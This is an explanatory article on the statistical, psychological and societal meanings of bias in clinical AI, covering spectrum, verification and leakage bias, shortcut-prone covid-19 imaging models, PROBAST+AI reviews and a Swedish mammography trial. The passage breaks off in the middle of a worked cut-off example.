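# Bias in clinical AI: its statistical, psychological and societal meanings and what each does to medical research

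## What do epidemiologists, psychologists and social critics mean by bias?

Bias has at least three established meanings in medicine and medical research. To epidemiologists, who study the causes and spread of disease in populations, it is a systematic error in an estimate. To psychologists, it is a regular departure of human judgement from a standard of good reasoning, such as logic or the rules of probability. To social critics, and in everyday speech, it is unjust treatment of a group of people. All three meanings apply to clinical artificial intelligence (AI), which uses computer models that learn from the records of past patients to estimate something about a new one, such as the chance that a mole is cancerous. Someone who calls such a model biased may mean that its estimates are consistently too high, that doctors misjudge its output, or that it serves some patients worse than others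 without good reason.

According to *Bias*, an opinion column in Public Health Post, the word had become largely a statistical term in biomedicine by the 1970s but kept its tone of moral disapproval. The mixture still confuses newcomers. Shenson, Sheares and Fearce (2025) report in *What Should Health Professions Students Learn About Data Bias?* that students are often surprised that the term, as epidemiologists use it, supposedly has nothing to do with prejudice.

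### Statistical bias

A study produces an estimate of some true quantity, such as the average blood pressure of a town or the share of cancers that a model detects. If researchers could repeat the study many times with new participants, the estimates would scatter. Statistical bias is the distance between the centre of that scatter and the truth:

bias = E[estimate] − true value

Here E[estimate], the expected value, is the average over all the samples that the same procedure could draw. The scatter around that average is random error, and its usual measure is the variance. To see how the two combine, split the error of a single study into (estimate − E[estimate]) and (E[estimate] − true value), then square the sum and average it over the repeated studies. The cross term vanishes, because the first part averages zero, and what remains is

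average squared error = variance + bias²

A larger study reduces variance but not systematic error, which would be present "even in an infinitely large study", according to the European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies*. If every cuff in a blood-pressure survey read five points too high, the average from 100 participants might be anywhere from two to eight points above the truth. With a million participants, it would be almost exactly five points above, and the narrow margin of error would make the wrong figure look trustworthy.

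In the 1970s David Sackett, a clinical epidemiologist, catalogued 35 types of bias, as *A critical appraisal of epidemiological studies comes from basic knowledge* recounts. Epidemiologists now usually sort them into three families:

- Selection bias: the way people enter or leave the study makes them differ systematically from the people it is about, or makes the compared groups differ from each other.
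- Measurement bias, also called information bias: instruments, questions or records misstate a variable in a regular way.
- Confounding: a third factor mixes its own effect with the one under study.

The standard example of confounding is an old association between heavy coffee drinking and pancreatic cancer. Heavy coffee drinkers were more likely to smoke, and smoking raised the risk. EFSA classes confounding as bias, but Shenson and colleagues treat it separately. So does *COSMOS-E*, a guide to reviewing observational studies, on the ground that the association is real and only the causal interpretation is false. Whether confounding counts as bias depends largely on what the study sets out to estimate. The figure may be a sound estimate of how often coffee drinking and cancer occur together, but as an estimate of coffee's effect on the pancreas it is off by a systematic amount, so the formula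 for bias applies. Keeping confounding separate is still useful in practice, because researchers can adjust for a confounder they have measured but can seldom repair a badly chosen sample.

When a study compares two groups, the size of a measurement error matters less than whether it affects both groups equally. Shenson and colleagues give the example of inaccurate scales in a trial of an obesity drug. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose untreated patients weigh 100 kg on average and treated patients 95 kg, so the true effect is 5 kg. If all the scales read 5% heavy, the measured averages are 105 kg and 99.75 kg, and the estimated effect is 5.25 kg, close to the true one. If only the treated group's scales read heavy, the averages are 100 kg and 99.75 kg, and a useful drug appears to do almost nothing. When recording errors that differ between groups put people in the wrong category,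 such as "ill" or "exposed", epidemiologists call it differential misclassification.

Statistical bias does not depend on the researcher's motives. A faulty blood pressure cuff biases an honest researcher's estimate, and a researcher's prejudice does not bias an estimate made with a sound cuff and a sound sample.

### Psychological bias

The psychological meaning of bias comes mainly from Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They argued that people estimate probabilities by heuristics, mental shortcuts that replace a hard calculation with an easy judgement. They compared this to how people judge distance by eye. People take sharply outlined objects to be near, which usually works but makes them overestimate distances on hazy days and underestimate them on clear days. The three heuristics they described are judging by resemblance to a type, judging by how easily examples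 come to mind, and adjusting from a starting figure.

In one experiment, people read short personality sketches, supposedly drawn at random from a group of 100 engineers and lawyers, and estimated the probability that each sketch described an engineer. Some heard that the group had 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and the others heard the reverse. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a sketch describes an engineer are the odds in the group multiplied by how many times more likely the sketch is for an engineer than for a lawyer. That multiplier is the same for both sets of readers, so the first set's odds should be (70/30) ÷ (30/70), or about 5.4, times the second's. But the two sets gave essentially the same answers. Even when a sketch was written to contain no relevant information, people answered 50%, whichever mix they had heard about. With no sketch at all, they correctly answered 70% or 30%.

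In a second question, 95 undergraduates had to say whether a hospital with about 45 births a day or one with about 15 would record more days in a year on which over 60% of the babies were boys. Of these, 53 answered that the numbers would be about the same, and the rest split evenly between the two hospitals. The right answer is the smaller hospital, because small samples tend to stray further from one half. Simple probability gives it about 55 such days a year, compared with about 25 at the larger one. Tversky and Kahneman reported that experienced research psychologists also put too much faith in small samples, and so ran studies that were too small and read too much into the results. This psychological bias in the investigators produces random error in their results, which is different from statistical bias.

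In *Homo Heuristicus*, Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) argue that mental shortcuts don't always make people's judgments worse, although the word "bias" suggests they do. They compared multiple regression, which calculates the best weight for each clue, with two simple rules across 20 prediction problems, such as which of two Chicago schools has more dropouts. One rule, tallying, gives every clue the same weight. The other, take-the-best, checks clues from most to least reliable and decides using the first one that distinguishes the two options. Regression fitted the known cases best, but both simple rules predicted new cases more accurately, even though take-the-best used only 2.4 clues on average, compared with 7.7 for regression.

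The explanation lies in the same arithmetic as before, with a term added for noise that no method can predict:

total error = bias² + variance + noise

A flexible method has little bias because it can take almost any shape, but it also fits chance features of the sample, which adds variance. Gigerenzer and Brighton illustrate this with an invented temperature record whose true pattern is a cubic curve. A quadratic curve fitted to 30 noisy observations predicts better than a tenth-degree polynomial, even though only the latter can match the true shape.

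The argument here moves from one meaning of bias to another. A person who ignores available evidence is biased in the psychological sense, because they break the norm of using everything they know, but their estimates may not be biased in the statistical sense. When the two researchers compared take-the-best with a similar method that also allows for overlap between clues, the difference in accuracy came almost entirely from variance rather than statistical bias. In one artificial setting, take-the-best had no statistical bias at all and still did worse than the other method. How well a shortcut works therefore depends on the setting and the amount of data.

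The two camps disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest, since Tversky and Kahneman themselves called heuristics "quite useful". They differ over whether judgement should be held to the laws of probability or to success in prediction. The 20 comparisons do not justify how readers judged the personality sketches, because those readers were given the make-up of the group and gained nothing by ignoring it. The comparisons also do not show that people commonly reason by such rules. *Homo heuristicus Outnumbered* (2011), a published reply, disputes the evidence that a majority do, which is a separate question from whether the rules work.

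### Societal bias

In its oldest social sense, bias is a fault of people, such as a prejudiced doctor or an unfair judge. Critics of technology and institutions extended the word to things that have no attitudes. In an influential 1996 paper, Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum applied it to computer systems that "systematically and unfairly discriminate" against some people in favour of others; their definition appears in Atomic Object's *Bias in Computer Systems, and Beyond*. A system discriminates unfairly if it denies someone a good, or assigns them a bad outcome, on unreasonable or inappropriate grounds. This can happen even if its designers wish no one ill. The bias may exist in social institutions before the system does, come from a technical constraint, or emerge only when people use the system.

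The fullest official statement of the structural sense is *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as Special Publication 1270. It describes systemic bias as the result of institutional procedures that favour some social groups and disadvantage others. This can happen without conscious prejudice if the majority follows existing rules. One of its examples is everyday infrastructure that people with disabilities cannot use. American law similarly distinguishes disparate treatment, which is treating a person worse because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex, from disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral-looking rule harms one group disproportionately.

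Better data do not always remove bias, because the fault may lie in the world the data describe. Hellström, Dignum and Bensch (2020), in *Bias in Machine Learning*, use the term historical bias for data that reflect an unwanted state of affairs, and stress that it can arise even with perfect measurement and sampling. For example, an accurate record of who received a transplant would preserve any injustice in how hospitals allocated the organs.

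If statistical bias means inaccuracy, a model that correctly predicts an unjust pattern can be discriminatory without being statistically biased. *A Primer on the Different Meanings of AI 'Bias' for Legal Practice* (Emory and Grossman, 2026) defines statistical bias this way, yet claims that all discriminatory bias is necessarily statistical bias. That claim would hold only if "statistical" covered every countable difference.

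The statistical and social senses of bias often apply to the same case, as when much of the cause of a statistical error is social. For example, large American household health surveys leave out people in prison. Shenson and colleagues point out that, because the United States imprisons Black men disproportionately, the survey data on heart disease in young Black men suffer from selection bias.

### Two definitions in one glossary

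*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025), a checklist for appraising clinical prediction models and the studies that build or test them, uses both senses in its glossary. It defines "risk of bias" as the potential for systematic error in the estimates of a model's predictive performance, and "algorithmic bias" as a model's predictions benefiting or disadvantaging certain groups without a justified reason.

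The first definition concerns what a study reports about a model, and the second concerns how the model affects people. Either kind of bias can occur without the other. Suppose a model detects 90% of heart attacks in men and 70% in women, and a careful study reports exactly those figures. The study has a low risk of bias, but the model is algorithmically biased if nothing justifies the gap. Now suppose a model serves men and women equally well, but its developers test it on the same patients they used to build it. Their estimate of its performance will probably be too high, even though the model is fair to both sexes. Readers told that a model has "passed a bias assessment" therefore need to know which kind of bias was assessed.

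Moons and colleagues distinguish statistical bias from imprecision, the wide margin of error that comes from testing a model on few patients. They also do not call a badly built model biased, because during construction there is no true performance from which an estimate could differ. They say instead that such a model has low "quality". Like "bias", "discrimination" has both a technical and an ordinary meaning. In their glossary it is a desirable property, the ability of a model to separate people who have a disease from people who do not, but elsewhere in the article they warn against discrimination in the ordinary sense.

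Engineers use "bias" in two more technical senses, neither of which implies a fault. Lindloff and Siegert (2025) explain in *Defining bias in AI-systems* that a "bias" in a neural network is a constant added to the weighted sum of a unit's inputs to shift the point at which the unit responds. "Inductive bias" is the preference for some patterns over others that any learning method needs, because endlessly many patterns fit the same data.

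### Attempts to put the meanings in order

Schwartz and colleagues sort bias by its source. Systemic bias comes from institutions, statistical and computational bias from datasets and algorithms, and human bias from the ways people think when they build or use a system. They criticize the habit of treating bias as a purely technical problem, which overlooks institutions and users. They add that human biases are mostly implicit, so being aware of them does not mean people can control them.

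This classification is useful as a list of places to look for bias, but its categories overlap. The bias in the household survey that leaves out prisoners is statistical because the sample is unrepresentative, and systemic because a standing rule about whom to interview produced that sample. The human category also groups unconscious attitudes with the tendency to stay too close to a starting figure, though the first is chiefly a concern of justice and the second of logic.

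Waters and Honenberger (2025), in *AI biases as asymmetries*, look instead for what all the uses have in common. Following the philosopher Thomas Kelly, they define bias as "violation of a contextually relevant symmetry standard". A fair coin lands heads and tails equally often, and a biased coin breaks that symmetry. They reject an earlier proposal, that bias is deviation from a standard, as too broad. A crime deviates from the standard of lawful conduct, and an athlete may fall short of the standard for a team, but neither is a case of bias for that reason alone.

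Bias defined this way is not bad in itself. A hospital dataset with more prostate cancer among men than among women is asymmetric, and it would be inaccurate otherwise. Waters and Honenberger consider an asymmetry unacceptable if it makes a representation inaccurate, allocates something unfairly, or breaks a valid ideal of process such as logic or probability theory. These failures of accuracy, fairness and process correspond closely to the statistical, societal and psychological meanings of bias, respectively. One case can involve several of these failures. If a model of consumer preferences learns from unrepresentative data on women, it is inaccurate about women and, as a result, unfair to them.

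Under the single definition, anyone who alleges bias has to name the missing symmetry and explain why it ought to be there. But the blood-pressure cuff that reads five points high does so for every patient, so its fault is hard to see as a broken symmetry. Waters and Honenberger have an answer, which they apply to language models' wrong answers, that the asymmetry lies between the output and reality. But if a mismatch with reality counts as an asymmetry, nearly every error does, and the definition becomes almost as wide as the one they rejected.

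Symmetry can also be the problem. Lindloff and Siegert imagine a school curriculum designed from data on every child in the world. No group is missing from the sample and every child gets the same lessons, yet the curriculum fails children with disabilities. One can reply that it breaks some other symmetry, such as an equal chance to learn, but then the moral argument lies in choosing which symmetry matters, and the definition does not determine that choice.

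The three meanings also call for different evidence. Showing statistical bias requires the true value or a good stand-in for it. Showing psychological bias requires a norm of reasoning that fits the task, and showing societal bias requires an argument that a disadvantage is unjust. This is the best reason to keep three separate names, even if Kelly's idea captures what they share.

### Validity and the measures of a model

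Internal validity is how far a study's result is correct for the people studied, and external validity is how far it holds for other people and places. Shenson and colleagues note that external validity depends on internal validity, because a result that is wrong for the participants cannot be relied on for anyone else, though even a correct one may not hold elsewhere. *Science and Ethics in Epidemiology* classifies statistical biases by the kind of validity they damage. An unrepresentative sample damages external validity, while faulty comparison groups, faulty measurement and confounding damage internal validity.

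Construct validity is how well a recorded variable measures what researchers take it to measure. How often a person visits a clinic depends on how ill they are, but also on whether they can get time off work. A researcher who uses visits as a measure of illness may count every visit correctly and still measure the wrong thing.

This matters a great deal for AI because of the way a model learns. Its developers supply many past cases, each consisting of some facts about a patient, *x*, and a recorded answer, *y*, such as a diagnosis. The recorded answer is the label. In the common form that Hellström and colleagues set out, training is a search for the function *f* that makes this sum over all the cases as small as possible:

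Σ (f(x) − y)²

The sum does not include the disease itself. If the labels are systematically wrong, the model that reproduces them best will be systematically wrong too.

Sensitivity is the share of ill people whom a model flags, and specificity is the share of healthy people whom it clears. If 100 of 1,000 patients have cancer, a model with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80% flags 90 of them and, wrongly, 180 of the 900 without it, so one flagged patient in three has the disease. If only 10 of the 1,000 have cancer, the model flags 9 of them and 198 people without it, and the proportion falls to about one in 23. A doctor who takes "90% sensitivity" to mean that a flagged patient has a 90% chance of cancer has ignored the base rate, as the readers of the personality sketches did.

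Calibration is how closely predicted risks match the frequencies later observed. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 in 100 of the patients it gives a 20% risk turn out to have the disease. A well-calibrated model can still have poor sensitivity. For example, a model that gave every patient the average risk would be calibrated but useless for identifying which patients are ill.

### One skin-cancer classifier, three faults

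Family doctors might use a classifier to check photographs of moles for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The classifier gives each photograph a score, which is the estimated chance that the mole is a melanoma, and flags every photograph that scores above a fixed threshold.

In one version, the only photographs available for training came from a hospital clinic, where cancer is far more common than in a family practice. The classifier's average score in the practice is 6%, but only 3% of the moles are cancerous, so it has a statistical bias of three percentage points. The bias is the same for patients of every skin tone, and the doctors reason soundly from the scores they see. Training on ten times as many photographs from the same clinic would not change the bias.

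In another version, the scores are well calibrated and equally accurate for all patients, but the doctor mentally adds a tenth to a score if the previous patient's was high and subtracts a tenth if it was low. This is a psychological bias, because one patient's mole carries no information about the next patient's. Patients arrive in random order and half the scores count as high, so her errors cancel out on average in every group, and there is no statistical or societal bias.

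In the last version, the scores are again well calibrated for both light-skinned and dark-skinned patients, and the doctor uses them unchanged. But the manufacturer chose camera lighting that suits light skin. Moles show up less clearly on dark skin, so the scores bunch around the average and fewer cancers cross the threshold. The classifier flags 90% of melanomas in light-skinned patients and 70% in dark-skinned ones. The company's study reports both figures correctly. Its managers knew of a better lamp but concluded, with no error in their reasoning, that too few of their customers' patients had dark skin to repay the cost.

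## How can a study misjudge how well a clinical model works?

The manufacturer in the last example reported its classifier's accuracy correctly, but many studies of clinical models do not, usually unintentionally. Researchers may test a model on unrepresentative patients, confirm the diagnosis in only some of them, let test data get into the training data, or take their ill and healthy patients from different hospitals. Each mistake biases the estimate of performance in the statistical sense. Most make a model look better than it is, but confirming only some diagnoses typically inflates sensitivity and lowers specificity.

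### Spectrum bias

A model's sensitivity depends on how advanced the disease is in the people it assesses. Suppose a model flags 95% of advanced cancers and 60% of early ones. In a family practice where 40% of the cancers are advanced, its sensitivity is 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 60%, or 74%. If researchers test it at a cancer centre where 90% are advanced, they will measure 91.5%. Specificity also depends on who is tested, because a model that seldom flags healthy volunteers may often flag people with a harmless condition that resembles the disease. The error that arises when a study's mix of patients differs from the mix doctors will use the model on is called spectrum bias.

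Case-control studies, which recruit people with the disease separately from people without it, are especially likely to overestimate performance. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, the patients tend to be "the sickest of the sick" and the controls the healthiest of the healthy, which inflates both sensitivity and specificity. The article cites a comparison by Lijmer and colleagues of 184 studies, in which case-control designs overestimated the diagnostic odds ratio threefold relative to studies that recruited everyone from one population. This ratio is the odds that a test flags an ill person divided by the odds that it flags a healthy one. A test with a sensitivity and specificity of 80% has a ratio of 16. Tripling that to 48 would make both measures appear to be about 87%.

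AI developers often start from collections of this kind. *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* warns that vendors' datasets may contain more cases of obvious disease, or images taken under better conditions, than a screening programme would produce. Such collections can leave out many difficult cases. *Spectrum Bias and Individual Strengths of SARS-CoV-2 Serological Tests* describes a population sample in which 241 of 856 people had antibody levels between clearly negative and clearly positive.

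Accuracy can vary between patients without any error in the study. Elie and Coste (2008), in *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, call this variation a spectrum effect. They call it a bias only when it also changes how far a test result should shift the estimated chance of disease. The 91.5% in the example is correct for the cancer centre, but it would be wrong to present it as the model's sensitivity in family practice.

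### Verification bias

Researchers check a model's results against a reference standard, the best available way of establishing the diagnosis. For cancer this is usually a biopsy, the removal of tissue for examination. Because biopsies are costly and carry some risk, doctors perform them mainly on patients whose earlier test was abnormal.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients have cancer, and a model has a true sensitivity of 80% and a true specificity of 90%. All 170 patients it flags have a biopsy, but only 10% of the other 830 do.

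| | With cancer | Without cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, all biopsied | 80 | 90 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 810 |
| Not flagged but biopsied | 2 | 81 |

Researchers who count only the biopsied patients will calculate a sensitivity of 80/(80 + 2), or about 98%, and a specificity of 81/(81 + 90), or about 47%. Their count omits 18 of the 20 cancers the model missed, which makes sensitivity too high, and 729 of the 810 patients the model rightly cleared, which makes specificity too low. The inflated sensitivity is the more dangerous error because it encourages doctors to treat a clear result as proof that a patient is healthy.

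If researchers know what share of the unflagged patients had a biopsy, they can try to correct the estimates by counting each biopsied patient in that group ten times. This restores the true figures in the example, provided that doctors chose the 10% without regard to other signs of cancer. Even then, the result depends heavily on chance. In about one in eight such studies, a random 83 biopsies would include none of the 20 missed cancers, and the corrected sensitivity would be 100%. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* is a simulation study of this situation, in which there are few false negatives. In its invented example, the biopsied patients alone yield a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 58%. Weighting them to represent everyone screened changes these figures to about 57% and 91%.

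Verification bias was common in medical research long before AI. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites one review in which 26% of 145 studies had it without their authors noticing, and another that found it in 54% of 112 studies from major journals. It was also the most common bias in the thyroid nodule studies reviewed in *Integration of AI-driven ultrasound and molecular testing to improve diagnosis*. Usually only the nodules that surgeons removed had a confirmed diagnosis, and surgeons tend to remove the suspicious ones. According to the review, performance estimates for AI models trained and tested on such patients are likely to be optimistic.

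Some studies check every patient's diagnosis but use different methods for different patients. Flagged patients may have a biopsy, while doctors follow the others for two years. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* notes that this practice, called differential verification, can bias results in either direction. If a slow-growing cancer stays hidden during those two years, the study counts a missed case as a correct clearance, which raises both sensitivity and specificity. If a cancer begins only after the test, the study may count it as missed, which lowers sensitivity.

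Comparisons between AI and doctors that use old images can favour the doctors, because the doctors' readings decided which patients had further tests. *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* applied an AI system to 249,402 breast X-rays from a Danish screening programme. With its threshold set to match the average sensitivity of the first radiologist to read each image, the AI flagged 1,166 of the cancers found at screening, while those radiologists flagged 1,252. Of the cancers that surfaced between screenings, the AI flagged 126 and the radiologists flagged 39. If only the AI flagged a cancer, the flag counted as correct only if the cancer came to light within 24 months, and otherwise counted as a false alarm. The comparison therefore probably favours the radiologists.

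### Leakage

Leakage occurs when information from the test cases enters the model's development. Moons and colleagues note that it typically makes performance estimates too optimistic. Suppose a model is correct for 70% of new patients but for nearly all the patients in its training data, because it has fitted their individual peculiarities. If 30% of the test images come from the training patients, its measured accuracy will be about 0.3 × 100% + 0.7 × 70%, or 79%.

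A study can misjudge a model when developers divide a collection of scans by image rather than by patient, so that one person's scans end up in both the training and test sets. It can also do so when developers use data from all the patients to choose the most useful of several hundred blood measurements, and only then set some patients aside for testing, because their choice already reflects chance patterns in the test group.

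Trying many models on the same test data and reporting the best has a similar effect. *Performance of AI in Predicting the Progression of Gestational Diabetes* (Abd-alrazaq, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed models that predict which women with diabetes in pregnancy will later develop type 2 diabetes. Pooled sensitivity was 89% for the best model from each study and 76% for the worst. The best models may really be better, but in some studies as few as 17 women developed type 2 diabetes, so a model could easily have come first by luck.

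### Confounding by hospital or scanner

Suppose developers gather 1,000 chest X-rays of people with a lung disease and 1,000 of people without it. Hospital A, which prints a small letter in the corner of its images, supplied 900 of the first group and 100 of the second. A model that detected only this letter would have a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 90%. Testing the model on a random fifth of the images, set aside beforehand, would not expose the fault, because the letter predicts the disease equally well in those images. In use, however, the model would flag everyone at hospital A and no one at a hospital that prints no letter.

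The letter is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no medical connection with the disease. The type of scanner, the patient's position and demographic features such as age can also be shortcuts. If both hospitals supply some ill and some healthy patients, developers can compare the two groups within each hospital, where the letter doesn't help to predict the label. They can't make this comparison if every ill patient comes from one hospital and every healthy patient from the other.

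### The covid-19 imaging models

During 2020, researchers rushed to build models that could detect covid-19 in chest X-rays and CT scans, often using image collections that anyone could add to. In *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020) reviewed this work up to early October. They read 319 papers in full and excluded 258 that did not document their methods or data well enough. None of the remaining 61 described a model of potential clinical use. Using the original version of PROBAST, they rated 54 of the papers at high risk of bias in at least one respect and could not establish that the other seven were at low risk.

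The more successful model designs for diagnosing covid-19 from X-rays had reported accuracies of 88% to 99%. But 16 of the 61 papers used a collection of pneumonia X-rays for comparison and commonly failed to mention that all the patients in it were between one and five years old. The covid-19 patients were adults, so a model could score well by telling children from adults. Another problem is that staff often X-ray very sick, immobile patients from the front instead of from behind, so a model may associate the angle of the picture with severe disease.

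Leakage was hard to avoid because people kept repackaging the public collections into what Roberts and colleagues call "Frankenstein datasets". The makers of one such dataset combined several collections without realising that one of them already contained another. One paper reported an external validation, a test on patients from a different source, but its test collection included both of the datasets used to train the model. Only 12 of the 61 papers described a test on truly external data. Even careful teams could add to the problem, since many groups competing to improve results on one public dataset will eventually fit their models to its peculiarities.

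Roberts and colleagues also cite an experiment by Maguolo and colleagues, who removed the lungs from the images. They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random member of one group than to a random member of another. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Without the lungs, a model could still identify which collection an image came from with an AUC between 0.92 and nearly 1, and could "diagnose" covid-19 with an AUC of 0.68.

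In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021), Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee then tested directly whether models of this type relied on the source of an image. According to the Allen School (2021), their computer science department at the University of Washington, they suspected "worst-case confounding", in which all the positive images come from one dataset and all the negative ones from another. They trained neural networks on data combined as in the published studies, then tested them on images held back from the same data and on images from elsewhere. The networks performed well on the held-back images, but their accuracy fell by half on the outside ones.

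To find out what the networks were using, the team made saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a model's output. The maps often highlighted the image corners, the diaphragm and the markers that show left and right, as well as or instead of the lungs. The team expected a dataset from a single region to contain less confounding, but training on one led to a similar drop in performance on outside images. The researchers audited hundreds of variants on thousands of X-rays because chance in training can produce different models from the same data, according to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*.

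The fall in accuracy alone would not prove that the models used shortcuts, because patients elsewhere might have been harder to diagnose, but the saliency maps make that explanation much less likely. The models probably harmed few patients, because doctors usually diagnosed covid-19 with a laboratory test. At least one of the models, COVID-Net, reached several hospitals, but the Allen School could not establish whether the hospitals used it for care or only for research.

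### PROBAST+AI and the reviews that use it

*PROBAST+AI*, by Moons and colleagues, gives reviewers a more detailed instrument than they had in 2020. One part has 16 questions about how developers built a model, and the other has 18 about how researchers evaluated it. Developers build a model once, but others may evaluate it many times, and a sound evaluation can accurately show how poorly a badly built model performs. Both parts cover the same four domains: participants and data sources, predictors (the facts a model uses), outcome (what it predicts) and analysis. The assessor answers each question on a scale from "yes" to "no" and then rates each domain as low, high or unclear.

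The questions cover most of the problems described so far. For spectrum bias, the participants domain has a question on whether the inclusion rules produced a representative dataset. For verification bias, the outcome domain has one on whether researchers assessed the outcome in a similar way for everyone. The analysis domain of the evaluation part has a separate question on leakage. No question names confounding by source, but an assessor can raise it when judging whether the data sources were suitable.

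Assessors rate applicability separately from risk of bias, for every domain except analysis. Applicability is how well the participants, predictors and outcome match the assessor's purpose. A careful study at a hospital skin clinic might have a low risk of bias for every reader, but be highly applicable for a dermatologist and barely applicable for a family doctor. Combining the two ratings would hide this difference.

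Two recent reviews show how far ratings of bias and applicability can differ. Abd-alrazaq and colleagues judged all ten of their diabetes studies to be at high risk of bias but had low concern about the applicability of every one. *The role of artificial intelligence in the diagnosis and prognosis*, which covers brain scans after head injury, also rated all ten of its prediction studies at high risk of bias, but rated concern about applicability as low for two, high for four and unclear for four.

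Larger reviews have rated a somewhat smaller share of studies at high risk of bias. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Models for ICU Length of Stay Prediction* put 25 of 33 studies at high risk. Lei, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction models for mortality in patients with sepsis*, reviewed 84 studies of models that predict death from sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They rated model development at high risk of bias in 76% of the studies, and model evaluation at high risk in 66% of the studies that included one.

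These percentages depend partly on how strictly reviewers apply the tool. Lei and colleagues rated a whole domain as high risk if the answer to any question in it was "no" or "probably no". Moons and colleagues advise assessors to use judgement rather than do this automatically. At the other extreme, Smiley, Villarreal-Zegarra and colleagues (2025), in *Methodological and reporting quality of machine learning studies on cancer diagnosis*, used the original PROBAST and rated 89% of 45 cancer studies as low risk, although 98% reported no calculation of the required sample size. Eighteen of the low-risk studies had an "unclear" rating in one of the four domains. Under the rule that Abd-alrazaq and colleagues followed, those 18 would have been unclear overall, leaving 49% at low risk. *The Effectiveness of Machine Learning Algorithms in Predicting Healthcare Service Quality Metrics* also used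 the older tool and rated 33 of 46 studies as low risk. The reviews cover different fields, so their percentages cannot show whether research on clinical models is improving.

Evidence from tests on outside patients depends less on the assessor. The sepsis models had AUCs as high as 0.99 in internal tests, but the combined AUC from external tests was 0.79. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia*, found a combined AUC of 0.91 for models that predict preeclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure in pregnancy. Only six of the 26 studies they reviewed included an external test. The combined sensitivity in those six was 68%, with a likely range of 25% to 94% in a new setting. Results like these may mean that the internal estimates were biased, or that they were correct for the original patients and the new patients differed. In either case,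 a hospital that relied on the internal figures would probably find that the model performed worse than expected.

### A randomised trial of mammography

A well-designed trial can avoid many of these problems. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden's breast screening programme to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI support. In the AI group, software determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram and helped them detect suspicious findings.

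Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers not detected at screening but diagnosed before the next round or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial was designed to show that AI support did not raise the rate by more than 20%, and the interval lies just within that limit. Because the interval also includes 1, the trial does not establish that AI support lowered the rate.

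Random assignment makes the two groups similar, on average, in age, breast density, stage of disease, and the clinic and scanner they used, so differences in the patients or their hospitals are unlikely to explain the difference in sensitivity. Enrolling ordinary women attending screening, rather than women with obvious cancers and healthy volunteers, also reduced the risk of misjudging the software. The software assessed their mammograms as they came in, so these images could not have been in its training data.

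Randomisation did not remove differential verification, because only women with suspicious mammograms had further tests and the trial relied on follow-up for the rest. But both groups went through the same procedure, and suspicious findings in the AI group led to further tests, unlike in the Danish study of old images. It is still uncertain how much the additional detections matter. The published rates imply that screening found about 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that only about 11 fewer interval cancers appeared later. The next screening round might have caught some of the others, and some might never have caused illness. The gain in sensitivity was in invasive cancers, not in those still confined to where they began, so harmless cancers are less likely to account for most of it.

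The trial's internal validity is therefore strong, but randomisation cannot show that the result will hold elsewhere. It balanced the two groups, but women in other countries may still differ from the Swedish women in the trial. The effect of AI support was consistent across ages and levels of breast density, which is encouraging for populations that differ mainly in those respects. The effect may still change with other scanners, other software or less experienced radiologists. The standard of comparison would also be different in countries where a single radiologist reads each mammogram.

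*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* provides some evidence on transfer. It compared an AI system with human readers on 115,973 cases from five screening services. The AI detected 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 7.54 for the first human reader, and its performance held up in all five services. But it would have recalled 6.5% of women for further tests, compared with 5.5% for the first reader. In Sweden, where radiologists worked with the software, sensitivity was higher with no loss of specificity.

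## How does training data make a model work better for some populations?

A model can pass a careful trial in one population and still serve another less well, and the same can happen to groups of patients within a single hospital. Part of the reason lies in what training minimises. The sum of squared errors that developers make as small as possible counts every patient equally. If a share *p* of the patients belong to group A and the rest to group B, dividing that sum by the number of patients gives

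average error = p × (error in A) + (1 − p) × (error in B)

When 90% of the patients in the training data come from group A and 10% from group B, lowering the error in A by one percentage point reduces the average error as much as lowering it in B by nine. If a model cannot fit both groups well, training will therefore lower the error in A slightly even when this raises the error in B by several times as much.

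### One cut-off for two groups

Suppose a blood marker tends to be higher in people with a certain disease. In group A, the marker averages 0 in healthy people and 2 in ill people. In group B, the averages are lower, at −1 and 1. Within each group, the values for healthy people and for ill people each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1. Half of each group is ill. The model calls a patient ill if the marker is above a single cut-off, and training picks the cut-off that produces the fewest errors.

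For A alone the best cut-off would be 1, halfway between the two averages, and for B alone it would be 0. With 90% of the data from A, it is about 0.92. Lowering it further would catch more ill people in B but cause more false alarms in A, and the two effects cancel at the cut-off *t* where

0.9 × [φ(t) − φ(t − 2)] = 0.1 × [φ(t − 1) − φ(t + 1)]

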